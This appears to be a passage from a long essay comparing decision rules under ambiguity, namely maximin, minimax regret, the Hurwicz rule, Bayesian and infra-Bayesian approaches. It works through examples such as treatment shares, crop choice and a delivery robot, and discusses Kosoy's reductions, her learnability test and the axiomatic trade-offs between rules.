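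The treatment problem with a hidden contrast is hopeless for the same reason. There are two possible responses to such a game. Rustichini's is to lower the benchmark to what the learner can guarantee given the signals, and under this benchmark no finite game is hopeless. In matching pennies, for example, the learner can limit the expected loss to half a point per round by choosing at random. Infra-Bayesianism lowers the benchmark in a similar way. One difference is that Lattimore's version of Rustichini's approach counts the worst loss consistent with the signals, while Kosoy counts the reward actually earned. The 75% split would therefore have a regret of 0.15 per cohort under Rustichini's benchmark even if the innovation worked.

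The other response is to keep the demanding benchmark and look for the learner whose regret grows most slowly. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) points out that the rate of linear growth in hopeless games can depend on the algorithm, and leaves open how to define regret so that it distinguishes between such algorithms. Minimax regret already does this in the treatment problem, where the rate is 0.15 for the 75% split, 0.2 for treating everyone and 0.6 for treating no one.

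The conflict is much weaker when the contrast changes but the planner observes it after each cohort. Suppose the planner adds η · Δ to the share after each cohort, keeping the share between 0 and 1, where η is a small positive number. This method is called online gradient descent. Let u be any fixed share. If the current share is d, the adjustment changes its squared distance from u by at most

2ηΔ(d − u) + η²Δ²

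The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can never be negative. Adding up the changes over T cohorts therefore limits the planner's total shortfall against u to

1/(2η) + 0.18ηT

When η is 1/(0.6√T), this limit is 0.6√T. With T = 10,000 cohorts, η is 1/60 and the shortfall is at most 60. The table compares the largest possible regrets.

| Plan, over 10,000 cohorts | Against the guaranteed value | Against the best fixed choice | Against the true contrasts |
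|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo for everyone | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 75% on the innovation | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Adjusted after each cohort | at most 60 | at most 60 | at most 1,560 |

The adjusted plan comes close to the best entry in every column. The 1,560 is the 60 plus the largest possible gap between the best fixed choice and the best choice for each cohort. That gap is 0.15 per cohort and occurs when a quarter of the contrasts are 0.6 and the rest are −0.2. Unlike the fixed split, the plan also changes with experience. Starting from 75%, it would treat everyone after 30 consecutive cohorts with a contrast of 0.5.

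These totals hold only if cohorts are large enough to make sampling error negligible and each cohort includes some people on the innovation. If the planner always keeps at least one person in 1,000 on it, the limits rise by at most 2. If the share on the innovation has fallen almost to zero under this plan, the next cohort could lose nearly 0.6, so a planner who wants to limit regret within every cohort still has a reason to keep the 75% split.

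Hindsight regret also assumes that each past contrast would have been the same under a different share. Kosoy calls the goal in adversarial bandits "modest" because it considers only what another choice would have earned in the same round, ignoring any effect on later rounds. For a finite set of arms, the best achievable regret grows like the square root of the product of T and the number of arms. With infinitely many arms, a regret guarantee requires the reward to vary with the arm in some regular way. Drivers might change their routes abruptly when a red light exceeds some length, so the hindsight guarantee would not apply to the traffic-light problem, although Kosoy's would.

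### Rewriting minimax regret as maximin

Before infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy had proposed minimax regret for agents with incomplete hypotheses. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* defines regret against the true distribution, as Manski does. It also observes that the rule amounts to playing a zero-sum game in which the agent's payoff is its negative regret. In a later online discussion, Kosoy said that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

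One way to carry out the reduction uses the offset, the number that infra-Bayesianism adds to a policy's expected reward. Give each state s an offset equal to a constant K minus the best value attainable in s. The worst-case score of option c is then

min over s of [w(c, s) + K − max over d of w(d, s)] = K − (largest regret of c)

The option with the highest worst-case score therefore has the smallest maximum regret. In the treatment problem, the best attainable value is 0 when the contrast is −0.2 and 0.6 when the contrast is 0.6. If K is 0.6, the offsets are 0.6 and 0, respectively.

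| Share treated | Score if the contrast is −0.2 | Score if the contrast is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Maximin now selects the 75% split. The offset gives the planner a bonus of 0.6 when the innovation is harmful, so the harmful state is no longer the worst case for every share.

Kosoy discussed a similar effect in betting. If an agent's utility is linear in money and its beliefs form an ordinary credal set, she expects the best response to a single bet to be staking either as much as possible or nothing. This can change when the members of the set have different weights. Suppose the agent has 50 cents and can bet at even odds on a coin landing heads. Its set has two members, certainty of heads with weight 1 and certainty of tails with weight 3. If it bets 25 cents, its weighted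 wealth is 1 × 0.75 if the coin lands heads and 3 × 0.25 if it lands tails. Both equal 0.75, and any other stake has a lower worst case. As with the split population, the intermediate choice is best only because of the added weights.

The reduction also prevents changes of plan. The Bayes-Savage essay avoids them by fixing the whole policy in advance. In the rewritten problem, the agent can instead start from the offsets above, use the infra-Bayesian update, and will still follow the original plan.

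### Rewriting the Hurwicz rule

Kosoy has also reduced the Hurwicz rule to maximin. Let Θ be the original credal set, α the weight on the best case, and a* an option that the Hurwicz rule selects. Let μ* be the distribution in Θ that is best for a*. Now replace every distribution μ in Θ with the mixture

(1 − α) · μ + α · μ*

Under the new set, the worst case for any option a is (1 − α) times its original worst case plus α times its value under μ*. That value cannot exceed a's original best case, so a's new worst case cannot exceed its Hurwicz score. For a*, the new worst case equals the Hurwicz score. Since a* has the highest Hurwicz score, it also has the highest new worst case. Any option that ties with a* on the new worst case must have the same Hurwicz score.

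In the treatment problem, the Hurwicz score of a share d is d(0.8α − 0.2), so the planner treats everyone if α is above 0.25 and no one if it is below. If α is 0.5, the planner treats everyone, and the best case for that choice is a contrast of 0.6. Averaging every possible contrast with 0.6 raises the lower end of the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and leaves the upper end at 0.6. A maximin planner who believed the new range would also treat everyone, because the innovation would always be better.

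But the planner has no evidence that the innovation is at least 0.2 better than the status quo. The planner also needs to know which option the Hurwicz rule selects before constructing the new set, so the reduction doesn't help find it.

Kosoy was interested in how the reduction affects simplicity priors, and did not offer it as an argument for the Hurwicz rule. If the utility function has a short description and α is not too close to 1, changing the hypotheses this way produces another simplicity prior, so she considers the two rules essentially equivalent. If the utility function is complicated, the new prior favours certain hypotheses in a way that simplicity alone would not.

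### What the reductions establish

Both reductions are mathematically sound, but the rewritten hypotheses depend on how the planner values the treatments and which treatments are available, as well as on the state of the world. Suppose the planner decides that the innovation has a side effect that lowers welfare by 0.2 for everyone treated. The contrast in welfare now lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and minimax regret gives the innovation to half the population. The planner has learned nothing new about the treatments, yet the offset for the harmful state has to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The offset would also have to change if another treatment that worked well in that state became available.

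Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern in discussion with Kosoy. He thought a set of beliefs should reflect reality, and that fitting the set to the agent's attitude to risk might conflict with this. Kosoy answered that an ordinary credal set represents the claim that the world's true distribution belongs to the set. If it does, the agent is guaranteed a certain minimum. A set with weights or offsets gives a minimum that varies with the true distribution, and Kosoy suggested thinking of it as a fuzzy property of the world.

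In the treatment problem, maximin with the original range guarantees welfare of at least zero whatever the contrast. The rewritten problem guarantees a score of 0.45, and subtracting the offset gives welfare of at least −0.15 if the contrast is −0.2 and at least 0.45 if it is 0.6. Minimax regret therefore also guarantees a level of welfare, which is higher than maximin's in states where the innovation works.

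The reductions show that maximin can reproduce the other rules' choices if the planner may alter the hypotheses, but not that a planner should apply maximin to the unaltered range. Someone who accepts the reductions still has to choose which offsets or mixtures to use, and that choice replaces the choice of a rule.

### The argument from guarantees

Shah also objected to the worst-case rule itself. He saw nothing in the theory that required it, and thought best-case reasoning might give all the same results if other parts of the theory changed to match. People's risk aversion, which seemed an obvious reason to assume the worst, is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and none of the results he had seen depended on it. He suggested that the essential step might be to stop averaging over the unknown part, and that many decision rules could then work.

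Kosoy replied that under maximin, a patient agent earns at least about what a true, learnable hypothesis guarantees, and that best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee. A best-case planner would treat everyone in the hope of gaining 0.6, but could lose 0.2. She also thought the theory was closer to ordinary risk aversion than Shah supposed, because sets with weights and offsets can represent many degrees and kinds of caution.

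An early version of this guarantee appears in *Minimax forecasting*, which continued the Bayes-Savage work but replaced minimax regret with maximin. That version applies to an agent that has a prior over incomplete models, sees everything relevant and cannot influence the environment.

The prior also answers an objection that Kosoy had made to maximin. The Bayes-Savage essay considers an ordinary bandit problem. If a single credal set contains every possible bandit, the worst case is always that every arm gives the minimum reward, so maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer an arm that has given high rewards. Minimax regret gives sensible behaviour here because it counts what the agent would lose by ignoring a good arm. When infra-Bayesianism instead gives each possible bandit its own hypothesis, a maximin agent can also learn which arms are good.

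The guarantee argument answers Shah's suggestion of best-case reasoning well, but it does not show why the guarantee should concern welfare instead of regret, since the 75% split guarantees that regret against the true state will not exceed 0.15 per cohort. Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that bears on this. It concerns an agent that faces a series of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected reward for every possible environment, and wants to satisfy the strictest one it can. According to Kosoy, under mild assumptions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes ordinary maximin equivalent to this aim.

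The requirements could be "lose no more than 0.3 against the true state", then 0.2, then 0.15. No plan in the treatment problem can meet a requirement stricter than 0.15, so the agent would choose the 75% split. The theorem would therefore support the general form of worst-case reasoning without favouring either guarantee.

Guarantees that depend on learning also require that mistakes not be permanent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move leads permanently to either heaven or hell. The move that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no policy has low regret in both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of such traps. The guarantee argument therefore gives little support for maximin in a single irreversible decision, such as whether to build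 a dam.

### Kosoy's learnability test

Kosoy has proposed a more formal way to select a decision rule, based on whether an agent that uses it can learn. Each hypothesis assigns to every policy a credal set over possible histories. The test uses the k actions and observations that follow a random time in the history. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 determines how late that time tends to be, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. Each policy therefore has a credal set over short stretches of experience. A decision rule D gives every such set a numerical score, which must vary continuously with the set, and the policy with the highest score is best.

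A class of hypotheses is learnable under D if there is a policy for each value of γ such that, for every hypothesis in the class,

(highest score of any policy) − (score of the agent's policy) → 0 as γ → 1

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so its policy cannot depend on that. In the long run, the agent must still do almost as well, by the rule's own standard, as if it had known from the start.

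Maximin passes for a natural class of problems with finitely many situations, provided the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This condition excludes traps. Kosoy notes that weaker conditions also work, such as being able to force a return to the starting point.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Passes |
| Hurwicz rule, with any weight | Passes |
| Any rule whose score never falls when the credal set grows | Appears to pass |
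| Sum of the worst cases for two different rewards | Fails in general |
| Worst case plus a score that never falls when the set grows | Fails in general |

Kosoy finds the rules in the third row uninteresting because they treat the environment as if it cooperated with the agent. The Hurwicz rule is an exception to the last row. It adds a worst case to a best case. The best case can never get worse when the set grows, but the rule still passes because both cases use the same reward.

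Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rule passes the test. If one does, it could extend infra-Bayesianism in an interesting way. If none does, she thinks the result would be a new kind of justification for maximin, since as far as she knows, no axiomatic theory of decisions has used learnability as a criterion. But the test alone would not favour maximin over the Hurwicz rule, so she would also need her reduction of the Hurwicz rule, which changes the hypotheses.

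Minimax regret does not fit the form of the test. The score D(set) depends only on what might happen under the policy the agent follows, while regret also depends on what would have happened under other policies. Suppose the treatment problem includes a third treatment. Under hypothesis A, it is always 1 worse than the status quo. Under hypothesis B, it is 1 worse than the status quo if the innovation's contrast is 0.6, but 0.2 better if the contrast is −0.2.

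| Share on the innovation, with the rest on the status quo | Largest regret under A | Largest regret under B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Minimax regret selects the 75% split under A and the 50% split under B. Neither plan gives anyone the third treatment, so each plan has the same set of possible outcomes under both hypotheses. Any rule of Kosoy's form must therefore rank the two plans the same way under A and B, but minimax regret ranks them differently. Rewriting minimax regret as maximin does not remove this conflict, because the test uses ordinary credal sets without offsets.

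The test therefore neither supports nor excludes minimax regret. A comparable question that still makes sense is whether an agent that does not know the range at first can eventually bring its largest regret close to the minimum possible. It can in the simple case where data on L and H arrive whatever the planner does. The planner's estimates then converge on the true bounds, the treated share converges on H / (H − L), and the largest regret per cohort converges on its minimum. The Bayes-Savage essay expected a similar result for much more general environments. *Minimax forecasting* used maximin because the mathematics was considerably simpler, and left results for minimax regret to future work.

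## Hard cases for each decision rule

Neither guarantees nor learnability settles which rule to use under permanent ambiguity. We can also judge a rule by what it recommends in simple problems where most people have a firm opinion about the answer. Each of the five problems below is a hard case for at least one rule. All payoffs measure welfare. The infra-Bayesian agent considers two hypotheses, one informative and one vague, and averages their worst cases.

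### A meteor that may strike

An agent can go to work or spend the day saying goodbye to friends. A meteor may strike that evening, and the agent has no probability for it.

| | No meteor | Meteor | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Say goodbye | 10 | 1 | 1 | 90 |

A maximin agent says goodbye, giving up 90 on an ordinary day to gain 1 on the last day. Since a meteor could also strike tomorrow, the agent makes the same choice every day.

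Under the other rules, the agent nearly always works. A minimax-regret agent works because the largest regret is 1 for working and 90 for saying goodbye. If the agent can divide the day, minimax regret assigns 90/91 of it to work and the rest, about five minutes of an eight-hour day, to goodbyes. A Hurwicz agent works if α, the weight on the best case, is above 1/91. A Bayesian works unless the probability of a meteor is above 90/91, or 98.9%.

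Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent puts 95% of the weight on a hypothesis that no meteor will strike and 5% on a hypothesis that anything may happen. The values are:

Work: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95

Goodbye: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55

The agent goes to work. A critic could object that the 5% is just a probability of a meteor. In this problem that is true, because the meteor is the worst case for both options, so the agent chooses exactly as a Bayesian who gave the meteor a 5% chance would. Kosoy answered a similar worry, about having a stroke in the next few seconds, by saying that the agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance. The agent then plans for the worst case only within that limit. This works only if the agent has such a hypothesis to learn. An agent with only the vague hypothesis is a plain maximin agent, so it says goodbye instead of going to work.

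A defender of maximin can also cite *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag 2006), which examines problems where every possible payoff in the bad states is lower than every possible payoff in the good ones, as it is here. In such problems, the usual axioms for maximin don't require the agent to consider the bad states, so the agent can ignore the meteor and apply maximin to the remaining states. But the axioms also permit the agent to say goodbye. And if an ordinary day could go as badly as 0, the payoff ranges would overlap and the axioms would no longer allow the agent to ignore the meteor.

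Maximin can also fail to rule out a dominated option. If the table were changed so that saying goodbye also paid 0 when the meteor struck, working would dominate saying goodbye, but a maximin agent would still rank the two equally because both have a worst case of 0. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the vague hypothesis would add nothing to the value of either option, so the agent would choose work based on the other hypothesis.

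### An option that nobody uses

A farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. At first the seed merchant sells only rice and maize. Later the merchant also stocks sorghum.

| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Largest regret without sorghum | Largest regret with sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Maize | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sorghum | 7 | 0 | – | 10 |

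Under minimax regret, the farmer plants rice when sorghum is unavailable and maize when it is available. Adding sorghum raises the best possible result in a dry year from 4 to 7, which pushes rice's maximum regret above maize's, even though the farmer never plants sorghum. If only two crops were available, the rule would choose rice over either maize or sorghum.

The effect persists when the farmer can split the field. Without sorghum, the farmer plants maize on 4/9 of the field and rice on the rest, with a largest regret of 2.2. When sorghum is available, maize's share rises to 7/9 and the largest regret rises to 3.9, even though the farmer still plants no sorghum.

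The other rules score each option separately, so sorghum cannot change how rice and maize compare. A maximin farmer who must plant a single crop chooses maize whether or not sorghum is available.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives an example in which adding an option makes the choice riskier. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs, and either one or ten of them break. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing pays 10,000 or −10,000, going back pays 0, and opening the box to check pays 5,001 or −4,999. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If the robot can also take a gamble that pays 20,000 or −20,000, the maximum regret from checking rises to 14,999, while that from continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot continues without checking.

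### Is menu dependence irrational?

A change in the menu sometimes carries information. If the merchant began stocking sorghum because forecasters expected a drought, the farmer would have a good reason to plant less rice. A participant in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests excluding such cases by telling people about all the options first and then offering them a smaller menu. The participant could not think of any reasonable preference that would still depend on the menu. Minimax regret still depends on the menu if the farmer measures regret only against the crops on sale.

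A merchant could exploit this, but only if the farmer treats each offer as a new problem. Suppose the farmer has chosen maize with sorghum in stock. The merchant withdraws sorghum, and the farmer pays a small fee to switch to rice. The merchant then restocks sorghum, and the farmer pays again to switch back to maize. A farmer who foresaw both switches would refuse, because keeping maize and paying nothing is better in every state.

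A simple remedy is to measure regret against a fixed list of options, even if some are unavailable. A farmer who always counts sorghum will plant maize whether or not sorghum is available. But someone has to draw up the list. It might include crops that no local merchant sells or that nobody has bred yet, and each addition could change the choice.

Adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if the new option is strictly better than all of them in at least one state. Sorghum is strictly better in a dry year, but a crop that paid 3 in either kind of year would change nothing. The ranking also does not depend on the menu for someone with a single probability distribution, because minimizing expected regret and maximizing expected value then give the same ranking. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this to define ambiguity in people's behaviour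 as a failure of menu independence.

Manski gives a more practical reply to such objections. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), he and Jeff Dominitz distinguish between improving actual decisions and valuing consistency across hypothetical ones. A planner chooses from one menu, and choosing consistently from other menus does not by itself raise anyone's welfare.

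That reply is convincing when circumstances fix the menu of options, but much less so when interested parties set it, as they often do in public policy. An official who wanted the robot to continue could get that result by adding a reckless option to the menu. A planner who uses minimax regret should therefore decide which options count before anyone lobbies for a particular choice.

### A grant that pays whenever it rains

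A stallholder can sell ice cream or newspapers. The town then announces that it will pay every stallholder 10 on rainy days, whatever they sell.

| | Sunny | Rainy, no grant | Rainy, with grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Newspapers | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Without the grant, a maximin stallholder sells newspapers, because their worst case is 2 and ice cream's is 1. The grant is paid when it rains, whatever the stall sells. With it, the worst case for both options is a sunny day, and the stallholder switches to ice cream.

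TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call the condition that maximin violates "bonus invariance", which requires that the choice not change when every option gains the same amount in one state. Minimax regret satisfies it. Ice cream has a regret of 1 in the rain and newspapers have a regret of 3 in the sun, with or without the grant, so the stallholder always sells ice cream. A Bayesian's choice does not change either, since the grant adds the same expected amount to both options.

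The Hurwicz rule can fail in both directions. A stallholder with α below 0.25 switches from newspapers to ice cream, as under maximin. One with α above 0.75 switches from ice cream to newspapers, because a rainy day has become the best case and newspapers earn slightly more in the rain. A stallholder with α between those values sells ice cream throughout.

The grant can change an infra-Bayesian agent's choice, but only in some cases. Suppose the informative hypothesis makes sun and rain equally likely and the vague one allows any weather. The grant then changes the choice if the vague hypothesis has more than half the weight. The infra-Bayesian machine operator showed the same sensitivity, since the operator's decision depended on earnings in the case where the warning light stayed off.

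One defence of maximin is that the stallholder may care most about the poorest day, and the grant changes which day that is. This is a good reason if the payoffs are in money, since an extra coin helps more on a poor day. It is weaker if they are in welfare, because they then already count this extra benefit. The only reason left is a wish to make total welfare as secure as possible, and someone with that aim can reasonably treat the grant as insurance against rain.

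A drawback of maximin for a public planner is that it makes unrelated facts relevant. A planner using maximin to set emission cuts would need to know whether a world with severe warming would also be richer or poorer for reasons unconnected with climate policy. A planner using minimax regret needs to know only how the policies' outcomes differ in each possible case.

### What every rule gives up

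Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Later writers usually cite the version published in 1954. Some of the axioms are older. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that Hurwicz took his axioms from a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

The table compares the rules on six conditions. It has separate entries for the rule that gives every state the same probability and the rule that uses a single prior with unequal probabilities. For the Hurwicz rule, α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

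| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An equal bonus in one state changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swapping the labels of the states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
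| Mixing two equally good options never makes things worse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An option that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if every state has some probability |

The equal-probability rule fails the third condition because the number of states can depend on how someone describes them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option that pays 8 or 2 with one that pays 1 or 7. With two equally likely states, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the agent splits the second state in two, for example by the result of an irrelevant coin toss, and gives all three states equal probability, the second option has the higher average, 5 against 4.

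Critics often reject the rule for this reason, but Gustafsson proves that every rule violates at least one of five appealing conditions. These are transitivity and the first, third, fourth and last conditions in the table. The proof needs only three options.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second option | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third option | 2 | 2 | 1 |

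If states 2a and 2b were a single state, the first two options would pay (2, 1) and (1, 2). They would differ only in their state labels, so they would rank equally, and splitting the state must not change that. Swapping states 1 and 2b turns the second option into the third, so those two also rank equally. By transitivity, the first and third options rank equally. Yet the third is never worse than the first, and it is better in state 2a.

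Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all produce this tie. A planner could break it by discarding dominated options first, but ties would then no longer be transitive, because the first option ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the third beats the first.

Bonus invariance makes the conflict worse. It lets us subtract whatever the first and third options have in common in each state, so their tie implies that (0, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 0). An extra unit in that state is therefore worth nothing and, by relabelling, the same is true of every state. Adding the units one state at a time then makes (1, 1, 1) no better than (0, 0, 0), which no sensible rule can accept because (1, 1, 1) gives more in every state. Anyone who insists on transitivity has to give up at least one of menu independence, bonus invariance, indifference to splitting and indifference to labels.

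Minimax regret violates the first property, maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate the second, equal probabilities violate the third, and unequal probabilities violate the fourth. A planner who assigns unequal probabilities has to defend treating the states differently, and under permanent ambiguity the data can never confirm that judgement. An infra-Bayesian mixture violates bonus invariance, and also indifference to labels if its hypotheses favour some states.

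Puppe and Schlag, following Milnor and Chernoff, show that maximin and minimax regret share six basic axioms, including indifference to splitting and labels, and differ in the strength of two others. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies these six plus full menu independence and a weak form of Chernoff's independence axiom. Chernoff's axiom concerns an agent who has some chance of making the choice and otherwise receives an outcome that the choice cannot affect. That outcome may vary by state in the full axiom but must be the same in every state in the weak form. Only minimax regret satisfies the six together with the full axiom and the limited form of menu independence. Halpern and Leung report that Takashi Hayashi and Stoye later provided axioms for a version of minimax regret that uses sets of probability distributions.

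Accepting Chernoff's full axiom does not by itself lead to minimax regret. Puppe and Schlag prove a parallel result for "maximin joy", which measures each payoff against the worst available option instead of the best. An added option can change that rule's ranking only if it is strictly the worst in some state.

The axioms therefore clarify the choice but do not settle it. Gustafsson suggests avoiding the problem with splitting by treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably greatly increase the number of states, since somebody could bet on almost any detail.

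### An upper bound that nobody can check

A planner knows how a population fares under the status quo, but not how it would fare under an innovation. The planner has assumed that the innovation would change welfare by between −1 and 1. The innovation's promoters then argue that it could raise welfare by as much as 99, and no data can rule this out.

| | Lower bound | Old upper bound | New upper bound |
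|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation for everyone | −1 | 1 | 99 |

Under minimax regret, the share given the innovation is H / (H − L), where H and L are the upper and lower bounds on its benefit relative to the status quo. Promoters can raise this share from 50% to 99% by describing a larger benefit that nobody can disprove, even if nobody has learned anything about how the innovation works.

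A maximin planner ignores the claim, however credible it is, because the planner keeps a known status quo whatever the upper bound is. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that such a planner often keeps it whatever the data are. Under the Hurwicz rule, the α needed to give everyone the innovation falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

A Bayesian can discount the claim, but the decision depends on how much. Suppose that, apart from the claim, the Bayesian expects the innovation to lower welfare by 0.2. If the contrast of 99 has a probability of 0.1%, the expected contrast is about −0.1 and nobody receives the innovation. At 1%, the expected contrast is about 0.8 and everyone receives it. Few people could explain choosing one of these probabilities over the other.

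The infra-Bayesian agent is instead vulnerable to claims about the lower bound. Suppose the informative hypothesis is that the innovation raises welfare by 0.5, and the vague one allows any change in welfare between the bounds. The upper bound doesn't affect the agent's choice. With a lower bound of −1, the agent gives everyone the innovation if the informative hypothesis has more than two-thirds of the weight. If opponents persuade the agent that the innovation could lower welfare by 99, the required weight rises to 99.5%.

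When the outcome has no natural limits, both sides can exaggerate the bounds. If opponents of the innovation push the lower bound to −99, the minimax-regret share returns to 50%. The rule is not a good basis for policy in such cases because it favors whichever side exaggerates more.

### Giving states different weights

Part of the trouble is that a state either counts fully or does not count at all. A planner can dismiss the contrast of 99 as impossible or treat it as seriously as a contrast of 1. Dominitz and Manski want to soften this division. They give each state s a degree of membership, μ(s), between 0 and 1, a term from the theory of fuzzy sets. The planner then picks the option c that minimises

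max over s of μ(s) · [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

This is minimax regret with the regret in each state multiplied by the state's weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, so the planner can raise one without lowering the others.

Suppose the contrast is −1, 1 or 99, and the first two states have full weight.

| Weight on a contrast of 99 | Share given the innovation |
|---|---|
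| 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 50% |

At a weight of 0.01, the weighted benefit is 0.99, slightly less than the benefit in the ordinary good state, so the claim no longer affects the choice. In general, the planner can resist exaggeration if the weights fall at least as fast as the claimed benefits rise.

These weights also differ from probabilities when someone splits a state into two copies that each keep its original weight. The largest weighted regret stays the same, but a weighted sum counts the state twice. A climate planner could therefore give a doubtful model a low weight regardless of how many similar models other groups have built.

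Dominitz and Manski require that a rule ignore states with zero weight, and that giving a state more weight never switch the planner from the best option in that state to a worse one. Weighted minimax regret meets both requirements, but weighted maximin can fail them. For example, if all payoffs are positive, giving an impossible state zero weight reduces its payoffs to zero, which makes it the worst case for every option.

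Weighted maximin can also fail the second requirement. Suppose policy A pays 30 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while policy B pays 20 and 5. State 2 has full weight. If state 1 has a weight of 0.1, the lowest weighted payoffs are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the planner chooses A. If the weight on state 1 rises to 0.5, the lowest weighted payoffs become 4 for A and 5 for B, so the planner switches to B even though A is better in state 1. This reversal can occur with positive payoffs but not with negative ones, which the paper uses to illustrate it. A planner can avoid both failures by measuring each payoff as a shortfall from the highest possible welfare. The offset in an infra-Bayesian update serves a similar purpose.

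Dominitz and Manski also give a weight to a "residual state", which covers every possibility nobody has thought of. Welfare in that state is unknown, so they ask the planner to put bounds on it. Suppose a planner must give everyone the innovation or no one, and the known contrasts run from −0.2 to 0.6. The largest regrets are 0.2 for adopting the innovation and 0.6 for rejecting it. The planner also thinks an unforeseen problem could make the innovation worse by up to 5, but rules out unforeseen benefits. If the residual state has a weight above 0.12, the weighted regret of adopting the innovation in that state exceeds 0.6, and the planner rejects it. This gives the precautionary principle a definite form, though the decision depends on the bound of 5 and the weight given to the residual state.

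Halpern and Leung earlier put weights on probability distributions instead of states. They multiplied each distribution's expected regret by its weight and picked the option whose largest weighted regret was smallest. With equal weights, the rule is ordinary minimax expected regret, and with a single distribution it is expected-value maximisation.

Halpern and Leung's weights can also change with evidence. Suppose a passer-by tells the delivery robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance that they are is 90% if one cupcake broke and about 35% if ten did. Dividing each figure by the larger one gives weights of 1 and 0.39. With the original three options, the largest weighted regret from continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, while the largest from checking stays at 4,999. The robot therefore continues, and this evidence is a much better reason to do so than the earlier one.

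This method requires a stable source of data. Halpern and Leung warn against using it when each toss may involve a different coin, as in the changing urns. It also cannot help with a fixed quantity that nobody observes, because the weights within an identified set never change, just as a conditional prior never does. Dominitz and Manski do not update their weights when a planner applies minimax regret to a plan made before seeing the data.

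Planners who use weights therefore still need judgement, but they can express it more finely than with a list of possible states. Dominitz and Manski consider it an open question whether real decision makers will find weights useful, and they plan to ask some.

### A hunch about unpredictable bits

Rohin Shah raised the last case with Kosoy. In a bit sequence like the earlier one, another agent chooses the odd-numbered bits. The observer cannot model that agent but vaguely suspects that it favours 1. Someone offers the observer an even-money bet of up to one unit that the next odd-numbered bit will be 1.

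Suppose the observer expresses the hunch as a range, with the chance of a 1 somewhere between 45% and 65%.

| Stake | Expected gain if the chance is 45% | Expected gain if the chance is 65% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | −0.075 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A maximin observer does not bet. A Bayesian who puts the chance at 55% stakes the full unit, and so does a Hurwicz observer with α above 0.25. Only a minimax-regret observer stakes part of it, 0.75, which is closer to what Shah thought a cautious person might do.

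But the partial stake has little to do with the hunch. An observer with no idea about the bit, whose range runs from 0% to 100%, would stake half a unit on 1 simply because that bet was offered, and would do the same for a bet on 0. If both bets were available, the observer's net stake would be zero. Even with the range of 45% to 65%, adding the opposite bet cuts the stake on 1 from 0.75 to 0.5. This is menu dependence again, and it is hard to defend here.

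A Bayesian with logarithmic utility also hedges here, as in the x-pox example. If the chance of a 1 is 55%, the best stake is 10% of the bettor's wealth. The intuition in favour of a small bet may therefore partly reflect ordinary risk aversion.

Whether an infra-Bayesian agent bets on the odd bits depends on how often it can bet. Suppose its informative hypothesis gives each odd bit at least a 55% chance of being 1, whatever came before, and its vague hypothesis allows anything. A single even-money bet on 1 has an expected gain of at least 0.1 per unit staked under the informative hypothesis and a worst case of −1 under the vague one. The agent therefore takes the bet only if the informative hypothesis has more than 10/11 of the weight, or about 91%.

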